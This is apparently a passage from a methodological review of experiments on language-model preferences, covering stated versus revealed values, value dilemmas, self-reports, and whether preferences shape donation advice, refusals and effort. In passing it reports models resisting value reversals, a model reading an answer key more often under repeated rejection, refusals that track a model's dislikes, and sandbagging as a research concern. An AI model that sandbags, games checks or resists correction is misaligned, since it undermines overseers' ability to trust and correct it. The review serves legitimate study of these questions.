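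The score measures a stated attitude, and nobody tried to change the models' values in this experiment. Mazeika and colleagues note that the results don't show current models actively resisting changes. In other experiments, researchers have reported models acting to keep their values under training pressure.

A low score may also reflect something other than attachment to existing values. In a severe reversal, the model usually comes to prefer something it currently rates as very bad, such as a nuclear war, over something it rates much higher. The model could rate that future poorly because any AI with such a preference would be dangerous. Asking the model about the same reversal in a different AI system would help separate these explanations. Smaller models may also have scores nearer zero because they misunderstand the long descriptions, not because they accept correction more readily.

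### Controls for a sound test

A sound test needs a second instruction that is just as hard to follow but conflicts with no preference. For the medical experiment, the researchers could use the same probabilities and costs in a question about whether to discard a batch of light bulbs, after checking that the model has no strong leaning there. The table shows invented results for three models:

| Share of instructions followed | Conflicts with a preference | Equally hard, no conflict |
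|---|---|---|
| Model that resists | 60% | 95% |
| Model that lacks the ability | 60% | 60% |
| Model that always obeys | 98% | 98% |

The first column alone can't distinguish resistance from inability. With the second column, the difference is clear.

The test should also apply pressure in both directions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this with system prompts that argued for individual rights or for government authority. In English, the average gap between a model's answers under the two prompts was 3.10, out of a possible maximum of about 4. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest support for limiting rights by default but was also the easiest to steer, so a clear default position did not predict resistance. To find out which prompt moved a model further, its answers under each prompt must be compared with its default answers, because the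 gap doesn't show this.

Percentages can mislead in a comparison of prompts that favour a model's preference with prompts that oppose it, because a model near 100% has little room to move up. Odds avoid this problem. Suppose a model chooses poems over lists 70% of the time, and 95% of the time when the prompt favours poems. Its odds of choosing a poem have risen about eightfold. If an equally strong prompt for lists lowers the share to 20%, the odds have fallen about ninefold, so the model responds about equally to both prompts. If the share falls only to 50%, the odds have fallen by a factor of 2.3, which suggests that the model resists prompts against poems, provided it follows similar prompts where it has no preference.

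Neither control helps with a model that always obeys, because a firm order would hide any preference it had. The experimenter could instead start with a mild request, such as saying that a sorted list would be slightly more useful, and make it stronger step by step. If the model prefers poems, getting it to sort a list should take a stronger request than getting it to write a poem.

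## Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Researchers can ask a model which values it favours and check whether its choices match. They ask abstract questions, such as whether truthfulness or care is more important, and rank the values by its answers. They then give the model detailed dilemmas, infer a second ranking from the actions it picks, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

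Suppose a model answers messages for a nursing home, and a resident with dementia asks when her husband, who died six years ago, will visit. The model can tell her that he died, which favours truthfulness, or it can say that he isn't coming today and ask her about him, which favours care. If the model ranked truthfulness above care in the abstract and then picks the comforting answer, its choice counts against its stated ranking. But a person could hold that ranking in general and still think that this particular truth would only hurt her each time she heard it.

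### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas. It covers 16 values, including truthfulness, care, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. The ranking method is called LitmusValues, and the set of 3,000 dilemmas is called AIRiskDilemmas.

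Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 short questions about risky behaviour by AI systems into ten detailed situations, and the 3,000 dilemmas were drawn from these at random. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. Human raters checked 150 dilemmas and gave the labels an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well each value supported its action.

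Each choice then counts as a match between values, scored with the Elo system used for chess players. In its usual form, a value with rating R that meets an opponent with rating Q gets a new rating of

R + K(S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and K scales the change in rating. If truthfulness, rated 1,200, loses to care, rated 1,000, then E is 0.76, and with K = 32 truthfulness drops by 24 points. It would have dropped by 16 if the two had started with equal ratings.

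Chiu and colleagues obtained the stated rankings by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about every pair of values, in both orders and five wordings. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, however, the correlation between two unrelated rankings falls between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. The stated rankings were therefore no help in predicting the models' choices, but the correlations are too weak to show that those choices run opposite to the stated rankings.

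Part of the gap may arise because dilemmas specify the stakes and abstract questions don't. Someone who thinks care matters more than privacy could still refuse to read a patient's diary if the only benefit would be cheering her up. If the dilemmas tend to set serious breaches of privacy against modest benefits, privacy will rank first even for a model that gives it little weight in general. Several values can also support the same action, and all of them get credit when the model picks it, so a value can rise in the ranking because it often supports the same actions as values the model favors.

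The revealed ranking also depends on who is affected. Across ten models, when a value concerned people rather than other AI systems, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. A single ranking of 16 values averages over these differences.

Still, the revealed rankings reflected differences in what models chose. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

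### Averages that match no set of choices

Pooling many dilemmas can make a model look more orderly than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. Each model compared them at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

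In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that it favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and those rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

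An exact match is a demanding test, since seven principles can be arranged in 5,040 ways. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 individual rankings, so the average ranking was probably accurate at the top and less reliable in the middle. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. But Elo ratings combine results from different dilemmas in much the same way, and a rank of 8 out of 16 may not describe how a model treats that value in any particular kind of situation.

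### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific cases. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 23 general questions and paired each question with several concrete scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

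Gu and colleagues also measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It averaged 0.697 for GPT and 0.424 for Gemini, and they concluded that context has a deeper effect on GPT's internal reasoning. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, so neither is evidence about the model's internals. The divergence grows faster when the general answers are nearly unanimous. A fall from 99% to 59% gives a divergence of 1.22, while a rise from 50% to 90% gives 0.37.

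Some of the deviations Gu and colleagues report aren't contradictions. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians. It refused to swerve into two people. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning the principle, but GPT had only been asked about one life for five. Another general question is whether *people* put looks above money when choosing a partner, so the answer is a view about human behaviour, not a preference of the model.

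The dating scenario gives better evidence about explanations. GPT chose the more attractive of two partners when it answered as Peter, and the one with the higher income when it answered as Kate. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, although the two prompts differed only in gender.

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts required a choice. It did choose in the concrete scenarios.

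### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested how much such neutral answers matter. They repeated the LitmusValues comparison on 24 models and varied whether a model could answer "equal" or "it depends".

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
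| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When allowed to answer neutrally, models did so on between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. In the dilemmas, Llama models mostly still chose an action, while the 8B Mistral models were neutral nearly every time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped all neutral answers before calculating the rankings, which helps explain both the rise in the correlation and its collapse.

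Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above five of the other 15 values and creativity below five, and has no preference in the remaining comparisons. Under forced choice, it must break ten ties for each. If the ties all go against truthfulness and in favour of creativity, truthfulness wins 5 of its 15 comparisons and creativity wins 10, so creativity ranks higher. Without the ties, truthfulness wins all five of its comparisons and creativity wins none of its five. Dropping neutral answers to the abstract questions therefore removes noise and leaves the model's firm priorities, which are the most likely to show up in its choices.

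The same step can remove nearly all the data from the dilemmas. If a model takes a side in only 2% of 3,000 dilemmas, just 60 choices remain to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. Values that rarely appear in those 60 dilemmas keep ratings near their starting point, and chance largely decides their order. The correlation could then fall to zero even if the model's forced choices had matched its stated values perfectly. The remaining dilemmas may also be the easy ones, where one action is plainly wrong whatever value supports it.

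The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues also call the correlation unreliable when so few choices remain. They excluded neutral answers because keeping them would produce too many ties for a full ranking. But Elo can handle ties, since it was designed for chess, where a draw counts as half a win, and some rank correlations allow for them too. Another option would be to compare only the pairs of values on which a model takes a side in both settings and report the share of neutral answers separately.

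A neutral answer such as "it depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about truthfulness and care, but it is less informative as a reply to a dilemma that already supplies the details, where it may reflect training to avoid taking sides on moral questions.

Wording may explain some of the rise to 0.7. The questions that allowed neutral answers asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict, while some of Chiu and colleagues' questions asked only which is more important. A question about conflict is closer to a dilemma, so it could produce a ranking more like the one from the dilemmas even without the neutral options.

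Mahajan and colleagues then gave each model its own stated ranking as a system prompt, with definitions of the values and an instruction to pick the action supported by the highest-ranked value. This rarely raised the correlation. It rose a little for Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, fell for many other models, and fell consistently for the Claude models. They cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues that improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

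Even a model that followed the list perfectly might not have produced a matching ranking. If the highest-ranked value involved always decides the choice, a low-ranked value wins or loses depending on which other values support the same action. Its Elo rating then reflects those other values more than its own place in the list. The model also has to work out which values support each action, and its judgments may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels.

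### Reports about a single choice

A model's description of its general priorities might be inaccurate even if its explanation of a particular choice is accurate. Freedman and Toni compared models' stated reasons with a formula fitted to their choices, and many of the mismatches occurred when the two most influential attributes had similar weights. In the quarter of cases where these weights were closest, the stated reasons and the formula differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where the weights were furthest apart.

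Freedman and Toni also checked whether the formula or the model's explanation was the better guide when they pointed to different attributes. In 314 such cases, they removed one attribute from the problem and asked again. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore the better guide, though the models' explanations still had some value. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never gave symmetry as their reason.

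### Self-descriptions and later behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour in tasks. Eleven models filled in a questionnaire and then played a risky card game, answered questions under social pressure, rated and revised their confidence in answers, or took a word-sorting test of implicit bias. The questionnaire was either a standard personality inventory, with items such as "someone who is cautious", or questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully.

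The personality inventory predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did much better, but for some tasks only when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

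For social pressure, the models' self-descriptions were fairly consistent whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A model that has just read questions about standing up to a group may treat them as a hint about how to behave. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive correlation across separate conversations.

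These correlations compare runs of one model under different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. If the model behaved identically and described itself accurately in every run, there would be no variation to correlate. A low correlation can therefore result from very stable behavior as well as poor self-knowledge.

### Preferences in words and in code

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler test of whether 13 models' choices match their stated preferences. For each of 2,944 programming problems, a model first chose between two descriptions, such as code with minimal or extensive comments, and then between two pieces of code that fitted those descriptions. In a separate check, the researchers swapped the order of the options to see whether the model still chose the same one.

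| | Words and code agree | Same choice after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Prometheus 13B | 11% | 0% |

Qwen3 8B chose by position, so it looked very consistent until the options were swapped. A model that always picks the first option will agree with itself perfectly. Choosing by position can also produce low agreement. Prometheus 13B followed position completely, and its 11% agreement could come from favouring one position for descriptions and the other for code.

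GPT-5 mini's results are harder to explain this way because order affected it less. Random choices would agree half the time, so agreement of 25% means that it tended to pick the kind of code it had rejected in words. Agreement fell slightly, to 21%, when both questions were in one conversation. The model may have one stable preference about descriptions and another about code, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did about prices and bets. It may also have judged the code on something other than the difference being tested. In a sample of its explanations for choices about efficiency, Mokhova and colleagues found that it sometimes favoured code for its readability or its use of a particular library.

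### What a low correlation could mean

People's choices don't closely match their stated values either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and a set of everyday problems from Reddit, each with a choice of responses that expressed different values. Questionnaire answers and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The ten models made almost identical choices, and the people's average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99. Such close agreement suggests that some responses were better advice than others, in which case the choices are weak evidence of anyone's values.

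An unstable model would give a low correlation, because noise in either ranking hides a real connection. The usual formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one ranking × reliability of the other)

Chiu and colleagues measured how well Claude's stated rankings agreed across wordings (0.550) and how well its revealed rankings agreed across settings such as healthcare and education (0.762). If these figures are treated as reliabilities, noise would reduce a perfect correlation between stated and revealed rankings to about 0.65. This estimate is rough, but noise of that size can't explain a correlation of −0.318.

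If a model's stated ranking of its values and the ranking implied by its choices are both stable but disagree, poor self-knowledge is a better explanation than instability. An experimenter could test this by describing a dilemma and asking the model, in a separate conversation, to predict what it would choose. If the model predicts its choices well but ranks its values badly, it fails only at summarizing those choices.

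The summary may fail because the value words are vague. When Chiu and colleagues added definitions to their abstract questions, the stated rankings barely changed, correlating with the originals at 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.991 for Claude. This shows that the models read the words consistently, but "privacy" may still cover different things in the question and in the dilemmas, since its definition ranges from personal data to "appropriate boundaries".

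A model with no preference between two values would also produce a low correlation, because something irrelevant would decide each forced choice. Neutral answers suggest this, though a cautious model gives them too. It would be more informative to vary the stakes. In the nursing home story, the experimenter could make the truth gradually more useful to the resident, for example because she is about to sell her husband's house to pay for his care. If the model weighs truthfulness against care, it should switch to telling the truth at about the same point when the story is about a different resident.

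All of these explanations concern a gap between two kinds of answer, because the model only reads a description of each dilemma and says what it would do. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless call these choices revealed preferences. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior by having models write the dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. It reports that the dialogue departed from the models' stated values even when they reasoned explicitly. For the dilemma about manipulated test results, an experimenter could go further by giving the model the trial data and having it write the oversight report.

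## Effects of preferences on advice, refusals and work

A model that has chosen elephants over cockroaches in a hundred forced choices will probably do so again. Repeating the question shows that the answer is reliable, but the answer could still come from something other than a preference, such as the wording or the model's knowledge of what people usually say. An experimenter can learn more by giving the model a separate task, such as an essay on city planning, and telling it that a sponsor will save some elephants, or some cockroaches, if the essay wins a competition. The model doesn't have to compare animals to write the essay, so if it writes better essays for elephants than for cockroaches, the preference has probably affected its work.

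Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, set a similar requirement for states such as frustration. One of their three tests is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it broke the rules by reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The rise could also have a tactical explanation, since a model whose honest attempts keep failing has a reason to try another method whether or not it is frustrated. But a version of Gemma that they had trained to be less frustrated also broke fewer rules after the same rejections, which we would not obviously expect if the rule-breaking were purely tactical.

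If a preference fails such a test, the ranking behind it may still be sincere. Someone can believe that ending a distant famine matters more than her own pay rise and still work harder for the pay rise. Williams (2026) makes a related argument in *Do bots feel bad?* that experiments on pleasure and pain in language models do not adequately separate these states from preferences, value judgements and role-play. A forced choice between outcomes shows how a model ranks them, but testing whether the outcomes motivate it requires a task in which it can put in more or less effort.

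### Donation advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences carry over to its advice, refusals and task performance. The researchers, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, were interested in this because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model could hardly sandbag in pursuit of its own goals if its preferences had no effect on its behaviour. They note in the institute's summary that they did not measure sandbagging itself.

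The researchers tested five models from two companies, labeled Models A to E, on 72 entities that could receive donations. They don't name the models or the entities. To measure preferences, they asked each model about all 2,556 pairs of entities five times, alternating the order. They gave every entity the same starting Elo score and updated it only once per round of questions, so the final score is in effect a count of wins. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities directly, and the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

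Slama and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models simply favoured names that come early in the alphabet. They asked the models to sort the same entities alphabetically, which the models did almost without error, and the alphabetical order was barely correlated with the preference ranking (correlations of 0.06 to 0.09).

In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

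These figures are less impressive because the preference question and the donation question are nearly the same. In the preference question, the model picks the entity with "the most positive impact on the world". A user who wants to give money away, and mentions no other aim, presumably wants it to do good, so an adviser with no preferences of its own would give the same answer to both questions. The prompt for dividing the $100,000 even includes a request to give more money to the more useful entities. Answers to the pairwise preference question agreed slightly better with answers to the pairwise donation question than with the direct ranking, which suggests that changing "impact" to "donate" mattered less than changing from pairs to a list.

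The preference question also measures the models' judgements about the world more than their preferences, so the donation result mainly shows that the models apply a stable judgement when they give advice. That still matters to users, who may not know that a model has a fixed ranking of charities and will recommend the same ones to everybody.

A harder test would give the user an aim that conflicts with the model's ranking. For example, she might say she wants the money spent in her home town, where only a low-ranked entity works. If the model still recommended its top-ranked entity, or subtly leaned toward it, its preference would be influencing its advice at the expense of her aim.

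### Refusals

Refusals are better evidence because the user's question doesn't ask about them. Models often decline to say where somebody should donate. Slama and colleagues counted failed replies, most of them refusals, and found that all five models failed more often when the pair included an entity they ranked low. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Pairing two low-ranked entities produced more refusals than the sum of their separate effects.

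Models C, D and E also gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they preferred the entity. For their most preferred quarter of entities, 96% to 99% of refusals described the choice as the user's personal decision. For the least preferred quarter, this fell to between 51% and 61%, and more refusals cited a need to stay neutral. Model B cited neutrality in about nine refusals out of ten, whatever the entity. A reply such as "I must remain neutral" could therefore depend partly on the model's opinion of the charity.

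Controversy might explain both the ranking and the refusals. If some of the entities work on divisive issues, post-training may have taught a model to rate them cautiously and to avoid recommending them. The ratings and refusals would then correlate even if neither caused the other. Some refusals may also be sensible advice, since a model that thinks both entities achieve little has a good reason to suggest looking elsewhere. To separate controversy from preference, the researchers could have independent raters score how controversial each entity is, then check whether preference still predicts refusals among entities with equal scores.

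Preference also leaves much of the variation in refusals unexplained. The two preference scores accounted for between 5% (Model A) and 31% (Model D) of the variation in a formula that used them to predict refusals for individual pairs.

### Reading questions and longer tasks

The performance test most resembles the essay written for elephants. A user in a competition asks for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage and says that a correct answer will win $1,000 for a named entity. Slama and colleagues paired each of 9,427 questions from BoolQ, a standard reading test, with each of the 72 entities. The entity has nothing to do with the passage, so a model that answered each question as well as it could would be equally accurate for all 72.

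| | More refusals of donation advice for disliked entities | Higher accuracy on reading questions for preferred entities | More refusals of reading questions for disliked entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.57* | 0.15 | never refused |
| Model B | 0.76* | 0.55* | never refused |
| Model C | 0.83* | 0.64* | 0.69* |
| Model D | 0.66* | −0.24 | −0.54* |
| Model E | 0.81* | −0.10 | 0.23 |

*Statistically significant at the threshold set for that test. All figures are correlations.

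Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit. Model D tended to be less accurate in that case, and its negative correlation was also significant on a second set of 3,270 questions. Models A and E showed no reliable relationship between preference and accuracy.

The differences in accuracy were tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation between its preferences and accuracy can still be 0.64 because correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much. Every entity appeared with the same thousands of questions, so differences in difficulty cancelled out and even a very small effect could show.

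Model C behaves consistently with its rankings. It recommends the entities it ranks high, refuses more often to help those it ranks low, and answers slightly worse when they would benefit. Model D refused more donation questions about entities it ranked low, but it refused more reading questions when an entity it ranked high would benefit. A single tendency to help the entities it ranks high could not produce both results. The names may also affect a model's reading for reasons unrelated to preference, for instance by distracting it from the passage.

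The same models then worked as agents, with web search and code execution, on 53 multi-step research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 16 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times on behalf of each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. Preference had no significant effect for any model.

This is weak evidence that there was no effect. If half of the attempts succeed and each is independent of the rest, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench. An effect the size of Model C's on the reading questions would have been too small to detect. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that these tests had little power to detect small effects. The results do count against a large effect, such as a model abandoning a tenth of its tasks when a charity it dislikes would benefit.

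### Writing for a cause

Extra effort can also do little to raise scores on reading questions and security puzzles. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a trial, run before its tasks were chosen, in which models were told that a prestigious award and their professional reputation depended on the result. Their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming did not improve, apparently because the models already do their best on such tests. A favourite charity is therefore unlikely to raise scores either.

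Zhou and Ackerman therefore chose work in which quality can vary: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in a technical incident, and translations from Chinese into English. Their seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, are the ones whose forced choices fitted a utility scale well in all four domains, so they had rankings that could in principle have motivated them.

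Each model then wrote pairs of texts. Both prompts in a pair described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The prompts differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. For example, the sponsor might pay to save 1,000 Buddhists from a terminal illness in one and a single atheist in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the sentence about the sponsor, and their majority vote determined whether one text won or the two tied.

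The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that quality could change at all:

| What the first text had and the second did not | First text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
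| A preferred outcome, against care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| An instruction to try hard | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The instruction to try hard told the model to use all the care it could and not to settle for adequate work. It made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It helped most with essays (84.0%) and least with translations (61.8%), which allow less freedom to add anything. Models that received it used rarer words and wrote longer texts, with incident reports growing by about 66 words.

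The harmful causes, such as funding biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, had the opposite effect. After the researchers removed outright refusals, the remaining texts were shorter and lost more comparisons than they won. Grant abstracts did worst, winning only 29.9% of comparisons against abstracts written with no sponsor.

### Why a preferred cause did not help

Coarse judging can't easily explain the result for preferred outcomes, because the judges detected the effect of replacing "skilled" with "world-class" in a long prompt. Measurements made without the judges gave similar results. Of 59 text features, such as length and variety of vocabulary, 88.1% moved in the direction the judges favoured when the model was told to try hard, but only 52.5% did so for a preferred outcome, about what chance would produce.

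This study could still have missed a very small effect. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs that compared preferred with dispreferred outcomes, and the win rates exclude ties. Even at the top of the interval, 53.6%, a preferred outcome would win only about 247 of every 1,000 pairs and lose 213, with the rest tied. An improvement as small as Model C's on the reading questions would be well within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

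The models also had room to improve. They wrote clearly better when told to try hard than when told that success would fund care at a children's hospital, but a preferred outcome produced no improvement over the hospital prompt. The hospital is an awkward baseline because it is itself a good cause. But raising the utility of the outcome also made no reliable difference when the baseline was a competition with no sponsor.

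It's harder to rule out that the models found the rewards implausible, since few essay competitions offer to rescue pandas as a prize. In an online discussion of the study, one reader suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that harmful causes did change the writing when presented in the same kind of prompt, and that when the models reasoned before answering, they more often treated the offer as real than questioned it. The effect of the harmful causes shows that the models read and used the sentence about the sponsor, but not that they believed it, since a model trained to avoid helping with weapons might hold back even in an obvious fiction. The models' reasoning is more direct evidence, although a model may have doubts that it doesn't write down.

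The reward was also uncertain, because the sponsor would pay only if the text won. That uncertainty could explain a lack of extra effort only if effort has some downside for the model. Otherwise, a model that wanted the outcome even slightly would write better if it could, even for a small chance of success.

A model could still care about the outcome of its work but, out of habit, put the same effort into its writing regardless. Post-training rewards good answers whatever the user's reason for asking, so a model might learn to write at a standard level unless the prompt asks for more. Telling the model to try hard doesn't rule this out, because post-training also rewards following instructions. Slama and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their small effects and suggest comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. Neither study has made that comparison, and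 Zhou and Ackerman did not test models without post-training.

The simplest reading is that the models rank these outcomes without being motivated by them. Zhou and Ackerman favour this reading and conclude that coherent choices alone are not evidence that a preference works as an incentive. Their experiment supports that conclusion well, but it gives much weaker support to the broader claim that the models have no motivating preferences, because of the outcomes it offered.

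In three of the four domains, even the worst outcomes were good. A typical ranking ran from one cockroach or one person saved to 60 elephants or 1,000 people saved. A volunteer might write an equally careful appeal for either end of the ranking, but no one has run the same experiment on people. The fourth domain, political policies, included outcomes the models rated as bad, such as a nationwide abortion ban or wider use of the death penalty. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. The researchers commented online that this advantage came entirely from policies and seemed to reflect worse writing for disliked policies rather than better writing for favoured ones.

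That pattern resembles the result for harmful causes, and both look like aversion. A model that writes a weaker grant abstract when success would fund a weapon behaves as though it doesn't want the weapon funded. But the weaker abstract may instead be a partial refusal, a learned reaction to dangerous topics that makes the text shorter. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves and didn't measure where each model would rank them. Adding these causes to the forced choices would show whether quality falls gradually toward the bottom of a model's scale or drops only where the prompt mentions something that post-training forbids. A gradual fall would suggest that the preferences measured by the scale have some motivational force, at least for bad outcomes.

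Preferences might also affect which tasks models choose, even if they don't affect how well models do them. When Gilg and colleagues told models that they adored cheese, the models chose tasks about cheese more often, and the internal direction that tracks preferences shifted with those choices (correlation of about 0.95). Researchers could test whether this direction can also affect effort by strengthening it while Gemma reads the sponsor's offer and then judging the essay.

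### Ratings of motivation

A reader of Zhou and Ackerman's study pointed to research that seems to contradict it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings were quite repeatable, correlating at about 0.88 between two attempts. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks in a separate conversation, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, as scored by another language model. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for ratings given after it.

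Differences between the tasks could produce these correlations. The list includes counting from one to a billion, which a model rates as unmotivating and also can't finish. Models explained low ratings partly by saying that a task was illegal or beyond their ability, and their ratings of how capable they were of doing a task were closely related to their overall ratings. In replying to the reader, Zhou and Ackerman's team made the same objection, that such a rating is partly a forecast of how well the model will perform. Their own experiment avoids the problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the reward.

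Some of the ratings also seem to repeat human attitudes. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Across 60 tasks, their ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical human would be.

Nahum and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the sponsor experiment, in which they put a short message that did not vary with the task before each task. A message saying that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard reduced effort, quality and length in every model. Messages meant to encourage, including a promise of $1,000, raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The discouraging message comes close to telling the model not to try, which is the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's effort instruction. The promise of money is a fairer test of an incentive, and it did not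 reliably improve the work.

Another reason for doubt is that the models chose a task more often when $1,000 was attached to it, and also when a punishment was. A preference for avoiding punishment would favor the other task, unless the models read the threat as a penalty for turning this one down. They may have treated both the offer and the threat simply as signs that the task was important to the user.

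### From economic questionnaires to games

Economists measure how much people care about others with standard sets of questions, such as choices between ways of dividing money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests whether a model's answers to such questions predict how it plays games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered 15 question sets, ten established and five new, and played three games with a partner. In one, players contribute to a common fund. In another, they risk a collective loss if they don't contribute enough. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

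To compare the two settings, Abels and colleagues described preferences with one formula. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, the utility of an outcome is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's payoff and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment. The number a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner, so a = 0 means pure self-interest and a = 0.5 means equal concern for both players.

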